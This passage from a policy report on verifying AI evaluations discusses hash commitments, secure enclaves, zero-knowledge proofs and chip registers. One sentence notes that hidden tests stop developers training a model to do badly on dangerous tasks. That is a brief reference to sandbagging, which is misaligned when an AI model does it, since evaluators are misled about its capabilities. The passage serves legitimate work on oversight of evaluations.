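If the institute had rounded both averages to the nearest five points, the new score could lie anywhere from about 43% to 97%. The institute could also wait until several new models were ready and add them all at once.

#### Sealed commitments

A sealed commitment lets an institute prove later that it did not change a secret test after seeing the results. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file.

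The institute adds a long random number to its file of questions, computes the hash of the result and publishes that hash before testing begins. The random number stops outsiders from using the hash to check their guesses about the questions. When the institute retires the questions, it publishes the file and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the institute hashes each question separately, it can reveal a few old ones and keep the rest secret.

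*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a model provider can publish a hash that uniquely represents the model's weights, so that later claims about the model refer to those exact weights.

The method takes little computation and works for a test of any size, but it proves only that the file has not changed. The questions may still be bad, and a dishonest institute could publish hashes of ten different tests and later reveal only the test that suited it. A standard could prevent this by allowing only one commitment per test round, recorded in a public register.

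#### Secret tests on secret models

When an evaluator tests a developer's model, normally either the developer sees the test questions or the evaluator gets the model's weights. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, avoids both. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the machine should not be able to read it.

In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported what they believe is the first use of an enclave to keep both a leading company's model and another organisation's test secret. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. One set of private questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another, designed to draw out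 content that would be harmful in Singapore. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer can provide a mock version of the model, so that the evaluator can write its test code without seeing the real one.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the hash of public source code that they have examined.
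4. Each side sends in its material over an encrypted connection, and no code runs until both approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The method has advanced a good deal since 2024, when the British institute and Anthropic tested an earlier version on GPT-2, an old model, with five rows of biology data. Trask and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the computing overhead at under 5%.

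Both sides still have to trust someone, because the protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together, and because the lowest layers of the chip's software are not public. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip makers would not help Google read their questions. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs access to the machine, which a cloud provider has.

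These limits matter most between rivals. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a Chinese institute might not trust an enclave built on their chips to keep its questions secret from the US government. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about its model weights. The two sides could each supply part of the hardware, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a large model.

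A test that returns only overall scores also makes mistakes harder to find. The teams in the Network's first joint exercise found their scoring errors only by sharing code and transcripts. Testers could first practise on an open model, where both sides can see everything, and then move the same code into the enclave. The simulated company network would be even harder, because the whole network would have to run inside the enclave.

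*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further by proposing a device attached to AI chips that would guarantee each side learns only the final result. The device could also run tests at set points during training. Developers would never see the dangerous task being tested, so they couldn't train a model to do badly on it.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. An AI developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

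Generating these proofs is still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured how long it took to prove a calculation on 16 tokens using an ordinary processor. GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds, GPT-2 Medium 222 and GPT-2 Large 526. GPT-2 Large has fewer than a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model.

Better methods and graphics chips speed up these proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* found that an existing system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and about two seconds to check it. At that rate, producing proofs for a test with a thousand questions would take four and a half days. The 2026 paper also offers a method that commits to a calculation in a few milliseconds, but its proofs have to include some of the weights. A company might accept revealing some weights once,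 but not for thousands of questions.

Other researchers are trying to make proofs practical for larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can share the work. Its proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer for layers no wider than those of GPT-2 Small. The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* is designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and to keep proofs the same size however large the model is.

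These proofs are better at keeping a model secret than at keeping a test secret. The developer has to run the model to create the proof, so the developer sees the test questions. An institute that wants to hide its questions still needs an enclave or something similar.

Proofs of training could be more useful for compute thresholds, because a developer could show how it trained a model without handing over the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. It adds up timings of individual operations on artificial data, so it does not show that anyone has proved a complete training run of that size. Some measurements also took up to 70 times as long when other people were using the same server.

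Summaries and sealed commitments are ready to use in a standard adopted today. Enclaves are worth trying between allies on models that fit on a few chips. A standard should not yet depend on zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models, though it could allow developers to use them as the proofs improve.

### What countries would have to reveal about their hardware

Checking a claim about AI often means checking the machines behind it, which can expose details of a country's chips. How much a verification standard demands depends on the claim:

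| Claim | What the country or company would disclose | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| A test ran on the agreed model in an enclave | The chip's certificate, its firmware version and the source code of the software above the firmware | The chip's design, the weights and the questions |
| A training run stayed below a compute limit | The number and type of chips, how long they ran, and records that someone can check | The training data and methods |
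| Nobody carried out a large run in secret | A register of advanced chips with their owners and locations | What most customers used the chips for |

The last claim is the most intrusive. Trager and colleagues suggest such a register, and would also have large data centres account for every advanced chip they buy. A full register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help the rival plan an attack. The public part could give national totals in broad ranges, while an inspector checked a random sample of sites.

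Verification equipment that works with any AI chip would reduce the need to share chip designs. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for such equipment but say that methods for verifying compute are still at an early stage. A standard written now should therefore state what a country must be able to prove and leave the choice of device open.

### Countries that cannot see the evidence

If the Seoul signatories choose the minimum amount of computation for the simulated network, most countries will have to accept that number without having seen all the evidence for it. They may also come under pressure to adopt it. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a country that refused could lose access to major markets.

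A vote in SC 42 offers limited protection. By 2025 the committee had 45 participating members, but Roberts and Ziosi heard that delegates from poorer countries were less active and often abstained. They recommend small, continuing grants and better training for these delegates. This support would help the delegates with the public text, but they still could not judge a graph they are not allowed to see.

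Exclusion can also make a standard worse. The people who notice a mistake may be outside the group, as when automatic graders in the Network's third exercise did badly on Kiswahili and Telugu. A small group of wealthy countries may also overlook how a rule works elsewhere. If a test requires a hundred long attempts on expensive chips, a regulator in a poorer country may be unable to repeat it.

Countries outside the group could choose a few experts to read the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, who would then say publicly whether it supported the number. The experts could not explain a disagreement in detail, but saying that the evidence was too weak would still warn other delegates before they voted. The signatories might reject an expert they considered a security risk, so the excluded countries should be able to nominate a replacement.

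The committee can also make exclusion temporary where the secret will lose its value. For the simulated network, it could adopt the minimum for two years and let it lapse unless the signatories have published the graph. By then, most of the models in the graph would be on the market, and any country with enough computing power could repeat the test on an open-weight model. Biological questions may have to stay secret much longer. For those, an excluded country could ask for its own specialist to join the team that repeats the test, and decline to recognise the results if the group refused.
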